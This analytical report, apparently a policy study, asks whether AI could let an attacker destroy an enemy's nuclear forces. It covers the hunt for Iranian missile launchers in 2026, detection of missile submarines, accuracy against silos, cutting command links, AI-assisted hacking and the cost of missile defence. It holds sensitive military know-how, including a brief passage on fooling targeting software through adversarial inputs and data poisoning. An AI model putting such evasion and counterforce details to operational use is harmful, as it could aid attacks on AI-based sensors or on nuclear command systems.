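The surviving share seems to rise as the war goes on, mainly because the estimates count different things. A launcher behind a collapsed tunnel entrance is out of action for Israel's purposes but still exists. Iran dug during the ceasefire, and by May it had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites, according to American assessments reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These assessments also suggested that American officials had overestimated the bomb damage.

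The attackers did suppress Iran's fire. The United States said that missile launches fell by almost 90 per cent in the first four days. But the rate of fire is a poor measure of how many launchers survive, because a state would fire less whether it had lost most of its launchers or its crews were waiting in tunnels. A nuclear launcher trapped in a tunnel might still be able to retaliate later, so an attacker would have to keep it trapped until the war was over.

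The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the count barely changed during a week of heavy strikes in March. This early evidence runs against the prediction of one military expert in the Irish Times article, who expected the hunt to get easier because more aircraft would be chasing each remaining launcher. Perhaps the attackers caught the careless crews first, and the remaining crews were more careful. If so, the success rate in the first days of a campaign is a poor guide to the chance of finding the last few launchers, which a disarming strike must also destroy.

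Even the most favourable numbers fall far short of what such a strike requires. In March, Israeli officials thought they had destroyed more than 80 per cent of Iran's capacity to fire at Israel and hoped to reach 95 per cent within days. If a country had 100 nuclear launchers, destroying 95 per cent of them would still leave five.

The size of Iran's missile arsenal was still uncertain after the fighting. In November 2026 American intelligence estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by ynet (Ben Ari 2026, in Hebrew). Officials had low confidence in the estimate because missiles in storage or ready to fire are so hard to track. Estimates before the war had ranged from 2,500 to 6,000, according to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan 2026).

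It is hard to tell how much AI contributed. This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* cites unnamed security experts who say that AI-assisted analysis, together with better satellites and airborne sensors, has greatly shortened the time between finding a launcher and striking it. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The attackers also had spies, drones and control of the air, and the public record does not separate the effects of these from the effects of AI.

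### Why a nuclear force would be a different target

Many Iranian launchers revealed their positions by firing. That helps an attacker in a long conventional war, since destroying a launcher after its first shot prevents any more. It is useless for a disarming strike, because a nuclear launcher that has fired has already retaliated. The attacker would have to find every launcher before it fired and hit them all within minutes, rather than over several weeks.

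Flying over the target is also much harder. Israel relied mainly on drones and fighter jets for its hunt, JNS reported in 2026, and even in Iran they were not completely safe. ynet's *Iran downs Israeli drones as fighter jets maneuver to evade air defenses* reports that missiles based near the launch sites shot down several drones. A nuclear-armed state would notice an enemy destroying its air defences and might treat this as the start of a disarming strike. The attacker would see the launchers up close but lose surprise. CSIS notes that the United States could not count on controlling the air over China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also considers Israel's method infeasible there, although it rates North Korea's air defences as no better than Iran's.

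Some differences favour a nuclear attacker. A nuclear warhead need only explode within a few kilometres of a launcher, while a drone's missile has to hit the truck. In peacetime many launchers sit in garrisons at known locations, so an attack without warning might catch them before they disperse. The Iranian campaigns therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a nuclear attacker could achieve. But they show that a well-equipped attacker with control of the air can now destroy many mobile launchers, which the coalition could not show in 1991.

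### How crews can hide from better sensors

Iran adapted during the war by dispersing some launchers to barns, thickets and the undersides of bridges, and by training crews to work largely on their own. Crews without the proper loading equipment could requisition civilian cranes. But a dispersed launcher needs new missiles, and an enemy can find it by tracking the trucks that deliver them. A nuclear crew, which may need to fire only once, can avoid much of this traffic by taking its missile and supplies along.

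Each way of hiding has a drawback. A launcher in a tunnel is invisible but depends on a few exits, which the attacker can watch or collapse. A launcher that keeps moving is never a fixed target, but it shows up on radar and wears out. Decoys make the attacker use up warheads or time, and they only have to fool the sensors the attacker is using. In 1991 Iraqi decoys fooled pilots who were looking at a blurred patch of heat. A decoy would have to imitate heat, radar and radio signals to fool a program that compares all three.

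Defenders can attack the software too. Horowitz and colleagues describe adversarial inputs, which are images or signals altered so that a neural network misidentifies them with high confidence, and data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a system learns from. A defender might paint a launcher so that the program classifies it as a bus, or spend years driving launchers along routes it would never use in a war. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had a complete solution to adversarial inputs. An attacker who relied on several sensors and programs would be harder to fool.

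Defenders have not rehearsed at full scale either. According to Bracken, no country has ever moved its entire mobile missile force out of its peacetime bases. Crews that hide well in a small exercise might do worse when every unit leaves at once, calling headquarters and queuing for the same bridges.

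## How AI could help find missile submarines

Satellites cannot photograph a submarine 200 metres down, because seawater absorbs radar and radio waves almost at once and light within a few hundred metres. But low-frequency sound can cross hundreds of kilometres of ocean, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening.

Sound also bends under water. It slows down as the water gets colder with depth, speeds up as the pressure rises, and curves towards the layer where it travels slowest. In the deep ocean this layer, the deep sound channel, carries sound very far with little loss. Shallow seas have no such channel, and sound there bounces off the surface and the seabed. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), a study of American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines, cites measurements near Hainan in southern China where a small change of direction weakened the sound by another 20 to 30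 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. According to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), warming seas will alter how sound travels, so today's detection ranges may not last.

Submarines have become quieter and the sea noisier. Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, has been rising about tenfold per decade as shipping grows. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which Stefanick cites as an example of how hard it has become for one nuclear-powered submarine to detect another.

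### What each sensor can detect

The ranges below come from Stefanick, from Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) and from CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection*. Most were modelled, estimated or claimed, rather than measured against a real missile submarine.

| Method | Range | Main limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar, long array on the seabed | 5–63 km against a slow submarine, 50–90 km against a fast one | noise in the sea | Stefanick |
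| Passive sonar, array towed by a ship | 1–6 km slow, 3–49 km fast | noise in the sea | Stefanick |
| Low-frequency active sonar | 50–100 km | reveals the searcher | Pimpale |
| Magnetic sensor | about 1 km; 6 km claimed for the newest | signal fades quickly with distance | Stefanick; Pimpale |
| Radar satellite | no reliable figure; detects wakes, not hulls | slow or deep submarines, wind | Stefanick |
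| Lidar (laser) | about 200 m below the surface | cloud, depth | Pimpale; CSIS |

Passive sonar detects the noise of machinery and propellers without emitting sound. The figures in the table come from a Chinese naval study of American arrays in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between Japanese islands. Covering the strait against a slow submarine would take two seabed arrays at the longest detection range and 25 at the shortest. A single array mainly gives a direction, so operators have to move the sonar or compare several arrays to work out the submarine's position.

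Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But because the sound also has to travel back, the echo that reaches the searcher is much weaker than the pulse that reaches the submarine. This means the submarine can detect the searcher from much further away than the searcher can detect it, and can turn away. Navies can reduce this problem by placing silent receivers far from the transmitter, which is easiest in waters they control.

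A magnetic sensor detects the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive has only about 2.2 times the range. Extending the range from 1 km to 6 km takes a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Quantum sensors measure magnetic fields through their effect on atoms. In an MIT thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy (2025) modelled a submarine's magnetic signal and concluded that these sensors would make little difference to the hunt for missile submarines.

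Chinese researchers reported in April 2025 that they had tested a quantum sensor carried by a drone, according to 19FortyFive. BGR's *A New Quantum Breakthrough Could End Submarine Stealth For Good* explains that the sensor is meant to remove blind spots at low latitudes, such as in the South China Sea, where the Earth's magnetic field runs parallel to the surface. That makes the sensor more dependable, but its range is still short. Even with a range of 6 km, one sensor covers about 113 square kilometres at a time, while American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

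Satellites could search areas of that size. Radar cannot penetrate the water, but a moving submarine leaves a wake of turbulence and underwater waves, which sometimes reaches the surface and changes how the surface reflects radar. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection fell steeply if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are normally both slow and deep. Pimpale accepts that wake detection threatens Russian and Chinese submarines in shallow seas more than American ones in the open ocean.

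Lidar measures the reflections of laser pulses, so it can detect a stationary submarine. Pimpale gives its present limit as 200 metres of depth and mentions Chinese work towards 500. CSIS traces the 200-metre figure to a US Navy programme for finding mines from helicopters, which fly far closer to the water than a satellite. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at about 7 km per second would need about 2,000 pulses a second and a laser of at least 2 kilowatts to hit a hull 10 metres wide with three pulses. If each pulse lit a patch as wide as the hull, one satellite would need about 500 days of continuous scanning to cover 3 million square kilometres. Sweeping the laser from side to side would be faster but would need more power.

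Lidar also fails under cloud, which covers 50 to 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. Waiting works better against a small fleet. If each submarine had an independent 40 per cent chance of being under clear sky on any given day, a single submarine would be visible on two days in five, but five would all be visible at once on only about one day in a hundred.

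Pimpale raises the speculative possibility of finding submarines by the neutrinos their reactors emit. Reactors produce these particles in vast numbers, and no shielding can stop them. Physicists recently detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kg, but the target was close to a power station, and the number of neutrinos reaching a detector falls with the square of the distance. The idea depends on a quantum effect that might make detectors far smaller, and Pimpale acknowledges that nobody knows whether it is physically possible.

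### Why the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines

Early Soviet submarine missiles had such short ranges that the submarines had to enter the Atlantic to threaten the United States. According to Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the US Navy took advantage of this by laying a network of microphones on the seabed, called SOSUS, which picked up noisy submarines through the deep sound channel from hundreds of miles away. SOSUS was too imprecise to aim a weapon, but the Navy could use it to decide where an attack submarine, the kind built to hunt other vessels, should wait. The attack submarine then followed its target, sometimes for the whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the ones they were following at least three times.

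The Americans did not have to search the open ocean for Soviet missile submarines, because the submarines had to pass through the narrow waters around Iceland. The submarines were also noisy enough that the Americans could follow them without being heard. In the 1970s the Soviet Union made the passage unnecessary by building the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from seas near the Soviet coast. The Soviets defended these patrol areas, called bastions, which were also too shallow for the deep sound channel.

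The Americans adapted by picking up submarines as they left port and by towing long listening arrays closer to the bastions. They also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled of the submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

One commander's memory doesn't prove that the navy could have sunk all the submarines, and much of the record is still secret. But the episode is a reason not to rely too much on public analysis. The US Navy seems to have come fairly close to secretly following a whole fleet for a long time, which the physicist Richard Garwin thought "inconceivable".

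Stefanick doubts that the United States will ever regain such a large noise advantage over Russia or China. Without it, a trailing submarine cannot keep up with its target and still stay hidden.

### Finding every submarine at once

Stefanick considers how long ten American attack submarines could take to find every submarine in a fleet of five missile submarines across 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the Russian or the Chinese patrol areas. The assumptions favour the hunters, whose crews detect everything within 10 km, never have a false alarm, meet no resistance and know which fifth of the area each target is in.

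If the submarines stay still, the search takes 63 days. If they move, they can enter water that the hunters have already searched, and it takes about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given one. The chance of having found all five by then is 77 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent after 60 days.

If AI tripled the detection range to 30 km, the hunters would reach the 77 per cent chance in 60 days instead of 180. The faster search could matter in a long war. For a surprise attack, the hunters would have to start two months early without being noticed, and keep tracking each submarine they found. In an ocean area ten times as large, which is closer to the size of the American patrol areas, the same search would take 600 days.

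A detection quickly loses its value once contact is lost. Half an hour after the last contact, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 79 square kilometres. After six hours, the area is about 11,300 square kilometres. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a submarine within 2.25 miles, which covers about 41 square kilometres. Two or three depth charges might be enough after half an hour, but at least 275 would be needed after six hours.

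Underwater drones could in principle follow missile submarines. They are cheaper than attack submarines and quicker to build. Stefanick reports a Chinese calculation that an American drone with an improved hydrogen power system could travel about 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, which would take 12 days, or 560 km at 19 km/h, which would take little more than one day. A missile submarine stays at sea for much longer, so drones would have to work in relays.

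If drones trailed a submarine in relays, nobody would know in advance where the next drone should wait, so drones would have to be spread across the whole area. If each could call for a replacement from 10 km away, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones on station, plus those in transit or repair. Longer-lasting batteries would not reduce the number on station, because the spacing depends on how far a drone can signal. A signal that carries 10 km would also probably alert the submarine. Pimpale suggests powering the drones with small nuclear reactors, which could make relays unnecessary. Stefanick answers that a sufficiently quiet reactor would make a drone nearly as expensive as an attack submarine.

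### Hunting in defended water

A hunter that waits outside a port does not have to search for a missile submarine, but the defender knows where the hunter must wait and can look for it there. The submarine can also lead a follower past friendly sensors, a manoeuvre that Cold War analysts called delousing. In a bastion, a defended patrol area near home, the defender can use loud active sonar, aircraft, minefields and drones that recharge nearby, while the hunter has to stay quiet.

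The two sides are in effect racing to detect each other. If the defender's sensors find the hunter at three times the rate at which the hunter finds the missile submarine, the hunter has a 75 per cent chance of being found first. More sensors improve the defender's odds even if the missile submarine gets no quieter.

Decoys slow the search further. Russia's Surrogat drone can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 km, according to its designers, though Stefanick notes that outsiders cannot confirm how well it works. A simple decoy can play a recording of the real submarine. This works better in shallow water, which filters out the high frequencies that would reveal the recording as a fake at a distance. A defender can also jam a satellite's radar or feed it false echoes, but convincing echoes require knowing the satellite's position precisely.

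All of this requires naval forces beyond the missile submarines. A state with a few submarines and little else at sea would have to rely on their quietness.

### What AI adds

The best-supported use of AI is separating faint sounds from noise. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, new kinds of sonar and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and that it did so gradually. Stefanick found that neural networks work best when combined with models of ocean physics, but still get worse as the signal fades into the background. False alarms are a problem, as they are with trucks, because a sonar search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour.

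AI may help the defender more than the attacker. A neural network learns from recordings, and a navy has years of them from its own waters, along with the true positions of its own vessels. It has far fewer recordings of enemy submarines, whose sound changes with speed, maintenance and new machinery.

AI might do more by combining sensors. Ordinarily, each sensor's data is processed separately and only the detections are reported. A system that pools the raw data first can pick out traces too faint for any one sensor to report, if together they line up along a plausible path. *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge* (2026) provides some support from measurements. It analysed 161,485 infrared frames, collected over three years, of the temperature disturbances that small underwater vehicles leave on the sea surface. Individual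 swirls in the wake were statistically identical to those made by wind, and standard detection programs failed. But the whole trail followed the vehicle's course, which the wind patterns did not, so a program that looked for trails might succeed. A missile submarine is much bigger and releases warm water from its reactor, but it also travels deeper, so the result cannot simply be scaled up.

Pooling requires getting the raw data to a computer, which is hard under water, and processing them on a drone uses scarce power. Kitware's *Advancing Undersea Soundscape Awareness*, about a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, names the shortage of computing power as an obstacle to running AI on underwater drones. Stefanick also notes a mathematical limit, a density of false alarms above which a given tracking system loses its targets even with unlimited computing. Better AI can help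 by filtering out false alarms earlier, but only if the sensors recorded something that distinguishes them from submarines.

Combining sensors also helps less if they fail under the same conditions. Four independent sensors, each with a 30 per cent chance of detecting a submarine, would together detect it 76 per cent of the time. But radar, infrared and lidar all work best near the surface, so a submarine that dives deep may escape all three.

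AI could also steer drones without human help, choosing where to search next and how to keep up with a target. Pimpale considers this highly plausible. It would remove one of the drones' weaknesses, but the problems of power and communication would remain.

### How long submarines will stay hidden

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years, to 2045 or later. Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, expects the five oldest nuclear powers to lose secure retaliation at about the same time, in 20 or 25 years (2041–2046), so the two forecasts are fairly close. Pimpale differs from both, estimating that in a scenario set in the 2030s, a state with a large enough lead in AI could build the necessary network in two to four years.

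Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, had long doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent, but wrote that quantum sensing had reopened the question. That reason looks weaker now, because Coy's calculation and Sanchez's review both count against it and the Chinese drone test does not show long-range detection. Gottemoeller's other argument, that cheap satellites and AI will make hiding impossible, applies better to missiles on trucks than to submarines. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues were more pessimistic about submarines in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), arguing that the task of evading so many kinds of new sensor "may be insuperable".

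Pimpale concedes that no single method is decisive and that better sonar alone would leave submarines ahead, but argues that the attacker could move faster than the defender. AI could help a leading state design satellites and software within a few years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven. The attacker might hide the network by adapting communications satellites such as Starlink to receive radar echoes. The mismatch in speed is real, but existing submarines can go deeper, slow down or release decoys. More satellites would shorten the gap between looks, but they wouldn't reveal a wake that never reaches the surface. None of the 2025 and 2026 results described above demonstrates detection of a slow missile submarine at patrol depth, so the estimate of two to four years assumes that the hardest part will be solved.

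The evidence favours Stefanick's conclusion, at least for quiet submarines in the open ocean, and Sanchez reached a similar one a year and a half later, after further progress in AI. But both rely on public science, so neither rules out a secret method that works. The Pentagon reviewed Stefanick's paper before publication and is unlikely to have cleared a description of such a method.

Graham and Singer write in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building sensors in five layers, from the seabed to space. Horowitz (2026) cautioned in testimony to a US congressional commission that public information about the project is limited. A network like this would probably work first near China's own coast, where it would help protect Chinese submarines.

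Stefanick's argument also assumes that the United States, Russia and China improve their sensors at about the same pace, so that each can protect its submarines as fast as the others learn to hunt them. Pimpale assumes that one side gets far ahead. Either assumption could be right for the great powers. But a small nuclear state facing the US Navy is already far behind, and its submarines may be noisier and have fewer routes to the open sea.

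## Silos, command links and missile defence

Attackers already know where missile silos are. For decades, thick concrete and steel protected them because most enemy warheads would have landed too far away to break them open. More accurate missiles have removed much of that protection, with little help from AI.

Engineers measure a warhead's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. If a warhead can destroy a silo from any distance up to R, its chance of doing so is roughly 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). When R is 100 metres, the chance is 16 per cent with a CEP of 200 metres, 50 per cent with 100 metres and 94 per cent with 50 metres. Raising the yield helps less than improving accuracy, because R grows only with the cube root of the yield, so doubling R takes eight times the explosive power.

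Pimpale reports two calculations by Lieber and Press. In *The End of MAD?* (2006) they modelled an American attack on Russian forces at a low level of alert. They counted 799 targets, including silos, garrisons and airfields, and assigned 2,890 warheads to them, or about 3.6 per target. In 2017 they noted that many countries had short- and medium-range missiles with a CEP of 50 metres, accurate enough for a five-kiloton warhead to destroy a hardened silo. No intercontinental missile was that accurate. With a CEP of 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough.

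Smaller warheads could make it easier for a leader to consider a strike. A 1986 study that Pimpale cites estimated that fallout from half-megaton explosions at American silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks an attack with 0.3-kiloton warheads might kill tens of thousands, and that AI could aid such an attack by improving guidance software. However, a disarming strike would also have to hit bomber bases, many of which are near cities.

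### What a vulnerable silo is still good for

A silo that cannot survive an attack still uses up the attacker's warheads. If an attacker aims two at each of the 400 American missiles in silos, it needs 800, more than China's entire stockpile and nearly half of Russia's deployed warheads. China's new silos would also use up warheads, even if some were empty. The exchange is worse for the owner if each missile carries many warheads. An attacker could use two warheads to destroy the ten on Russia's old SS-18.

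The owner can also fire the missiles before the attack lands. Silos are better suited to this than trucks or submarines because they can fire sooner and receive orders through buried cables. An attacker would therefore try to shorten the warning time. According to Pimpale, a missile fired on a low trajectory from a submarine near the coast could reach targets 3,000 km inland in about ten minutes. Lieber and Press thought Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand the attack and respond.

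Getting enough submarines into position is harder. The United States normally has eight or nine at sea, and Lieber and Press proposed keeping some out late while their replacements sailed on schedule. They also thought crews could prepare bombers without alerting Russia. Pimpale doubts this because Russian satellites would probably see the activity. If Russia noticed, it could disperse its mobile launchers and the plan would fail. The plan also called for far more warheads than the 1,770 the United States now deploys, although better accuracy would reduce the number needed.

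Only the United States, Russia and China rely heavily on silos. For the smaller nuclear states, the greater danger is that an attacker could block the order to retaliate or shoot down the few missiles that survived the first strike.

### Cutting the link between leader and launcher

An order to retaliate reaches each kind of weapon by a different route. Silo crews can use cables, which are cheap to bury. An attacker who sees where the cables are buried can bomb them later, but if there are enough cables, it may be cheaper to bomb the silos. Crews of mobile launchers depend on satellites and high-frequency radio, which nuclear explosions can disrupt for hours. Submarines need very low-frequency radio, because higher frequencies do not penetrate seawater.

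Even a rich country's command links can be few and vulnerable, as the American system shows. Pimpale counts 11 US military communications satellites in high orbit. The large ground transmitters for reaching submarines are easy targets. Aircraft with long trailing antennas can replace them, but they broadcast at about a ninth of the power, so an enemy could try to jam their signals. The aircraft stopped flying around the clock in 1991, so a surprise attack might destroy them on the ground.

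Some command bunkers would be hard to destroy even if AI gave an attacker their exact location. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI might, however, help an attacker find mobile command posts.

Killing a state's leaders would probably delay retaliation rather than prevent it, since nuclear states arrange for others to take over. Pimpale's rough guess is a delay of about ten minutes, which could be long enough to destroy silos before their crews received a launch order. But killing the leaders would also remove the people with authority to surrender, and a nuclear explosion in a capital would kill far more civilians than an accurate attack on remote silos.

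A small state's leaders may be easier to cut off from their nuclear forces because they have fewer command links. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of cutting each link, independently of the others, it has a 64 per cent chance of cutting both of two links but only an 11 per cent chance of cutting all ten of ten. The same reasoning applies to the number of leaders who can authorise a launch. A state that keeps its warheads in depots also needs more messages to get through, since crews need orders to release the warheads, load them and disperse before they can be ordered to fire.

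But small states have some advantages. Distances are short, so an officer could carry an order by car. Old telephone lines contain little software to attack. The attacker also has to know which links exist, which may be hard to discover in a secretive country. Delaying an order helps the attacker only if it can use the time to find the remaining weapons. A few hours might be enough to find ten launchers, but probably not 200.

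### What AI hacking changes

A cyberattack might disable a command network without a bomb, and AI is getting better at hacking. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

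This matters for nuclear command because much of its software is old and, in Pimpale's view, almost certainly has flaws. If an attacker obtained a copy of the software, a model like Mythos could probably turn those flaws into working attacks much faster than human experts could. AI might also help spies find a resentful former employee of a contractor who could supply the copy.

It is much less clear that AI could get the attack into the network. Many nuclear command systems have no connection to the internet. Isolation isn't complete protection, since the computer worm Stuxnet reached isolated machines in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. But Stuxnet could fail one week and succeed the next, while an attack meant to stop nuclear retaliation has to work within a particular half hour, on every route that could carry the launch order.

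Winter-Levy gives further reasons for doubt. The attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and the victim might treat any sign of the intrusion as the start of a disarming strike. The attacker also could not safely test its malware on the real network, and a replica would be only as accurate as its knowledge of a secret system. Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws in their existing software.

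Pimpale thinks AI could overturn nuclear deterrence, but he considers it unlikely that an attacker could hack an early warning system outright. He expects AI to help an attacker confuse or delay the system's operators, or make them doubt a genuine warning. The 2026 evidence supports this kind of danger better than the idea that an attacker could switch off an enemy's arsenal. The danger is greatest for a state that relies on launching within minutes, because even a short delay could prevent it from launching in time.

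### Why missile defence weighs most on small forces

Missile defence can make up for an imperfect first strike. Suppose the attacker's interceptors have an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each surviving missile. If two missiles survive, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. If ten survive, it is about 89 per cent.

| Missiles fired in retaliation | At least one gets through, 80% interception | At least one gets through, 95% interception |
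|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92% |

The effect is clearer when missile defence is combined with a first strike. Suppose the strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and interceptors stop 80 per cent of the missiles that the survivors fire. Each launcher then has a 2 per cent chance of delivering its missile. For a force of ten, the chance that at least one missile gets through falls from 65 per cent without interceptors to 18 per cent with them. For a force of 100, it falls only from almost 100 per cent to 87 per cent.

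A large salvo also leaves fewer interceptors for each warhead. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* says even a moderate attack would overwhelm them. Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55 per cent chance of success, so two fired at the same warhead would stop it about 80 per cent of the time, and four about 96 per cent. With 40 interceptors against ten warheads, the defender could fire four at each, and the chance of at least one warhead getting through would be 34 per cent. Against twenty warheads, the defender could fire only two at each, and the chance would be 99 per cent. One American submarine carries 80 to 100 warheads, more than the total number of interceptors.

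These figures assume that interceptors fail independently. In practice, whatever defeats one may defeat them all, in which case the success rate stays at 55 per cent even with a second shot.

Decoys are the most likely cause. Winter-Levy argues that they will continue to favour attacking missiles over missile defences, and recommends the physicist Laura Grego's work on how that contest is likely to develop. In space there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead, so the two travel together for perhaps 20 minutes. The atmosphere separates them as they fall back to Earth, but that leaves less than 30 seconds for an interception. If each of two warheads travelled with nine convincing decoys, the defence would have to fire at 20 objects. Forty interceptors would allow two shots at each, so the chance of a warhead getting through would be back to 36 per cent.

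AI could help tell warheads from decoys by comparing data from several sensors. But it would have to learn from examples of enemy decoys, which rivals hide. Winter-Levy suggests that a rival who expected to be watched could also corrupt this data by distorting its missile tests. Pimpale proposes shining lasers at the objects to tell them apart, which takes less energy than destroying them. A small state that has tested few long-range missiles may have no convincing decoys, which would make its missiles easier to stop than Russia's.

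### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger American missile defence, now called Golden Dome, to counter attacks by Russia and China as well as by weaker states. The official plan has since become more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described two stages. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to stop attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders. By 2035 it would add new technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

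The most disputed part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, when they are bright and have not released their warheads or decoys. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests, and flight tests should begin in 2027. But Defense One (2026) had reported in May that he conceded the interceptors might be too expensive.

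Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that met the order's requirements would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon refused to brief the office on Golden Dome's design, so the two figures probably describe different systems. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group.

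TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* describes what the budget office's figure would buy. The space layer alone would cost $743 billion and could engage ten missiles at once, or about $74 billion for each missile engaged. Most of its 7,800 interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. They would fall out of orbit after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they already have.

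Funding for even the official plan is uncertain. Less than $400 million of the $17.5 billion request for 2027 would come from the regular defence budget, according to Defense One's *Trump's $18B Golden Dome request bets almost entirely on reconciliation* (2026). The rest depended on a special budget bill that the Senate's Republican leader said in September was unlikely to pass. In November a Republican-led committee slashed the request in its draft spending bill (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026).

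In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) calculated how many orbiting interceptors would be needed against different missiles. The table shows their results for interceptors that reach 4 km per second and start moving 30 seconds after a missile is launched. The figures assume one interceptor is fired at each missile, so firing two would double them.

| Missiles launched together | Time available to hit them | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Cost per year |
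|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean, from one mobile base (hypothetical fast-burning type) | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $5 billion |
| 110 Chinese, from one silo field | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmats, from one silo field | 345 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2 billion |

The four North Korean missiles require more than twice as many interceptors as the 34 Russian ones because their engines burn out so quickly. In the 70 seconds left after the delay, an interceptor can travel 280 km. Against a Sarmat it has 315 seconds and can travel 1,260 km, so it covers about 20 times the area. The Sarmat figure includes 100 seconds after the engines stop, when some warheads may already have separated. North Korea may not be able to build such a fast-burning missile yet, but faster-burning missiles give a small state a way to make this kind of defence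 much more expensive without building more warheads.

AI could help most by shortening the delay. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed in the North Korean case from 9,141 to 3,830. But nobody would have time to check the decision, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

Orbiting interceptors are also better at stopping scattered missiles than a large group launched together. A submarine can exhaust the interceptors overhead by firing ten missiles in quick succession, while a surviving launch truck fires only one. If a few trucks have lost contact with each other and cannot coordinate their launches, their missiles would be especially easy to stop.

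### Could AI make defence cheaper than attack?

Missile defence has usually cost more than the missiles it is meant to stop. The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of countering it. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. At those prices, the attacker can always build more missiles than the defender can afford to intercept. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival without good AI still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage.

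Pimpale expects this because much of the cost of aerospace equipment is office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The rest is mostly testing and design. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending. Administration and sales make up another 21 to 22 per cent.

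The company accounts support a smaller saving than the example does. If AI made research, administration and sales free, the remaining costs would still be 31 to 51 per cent of the total, so the price would fall by a factor of two or three rather than a hundred. A tenfold fall would also require deep cuts in manufacturing costs. Pimpale expects some cuts there, because manufacturing includes engineering and inspection, and because mass production would spread design costs over many more units.

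Launch adds to the cost of space-based interceptors. Lair and colleagues estimate that a satellite carrying an interceptor with a speed of 4 km per second would weigh about 715 kg. Launching it would cost about $3 million at the current Falcon 9 price of about $4,200 per kilogram, or about $360,000 at the $500 per kilogram that the budget office assumes for future rockets. Pimpale's figure of $20 billion for 100,000 interceptors works out to only $200,000 each, including launch, so it would require much lighter interceptors or still cheaper rockets.

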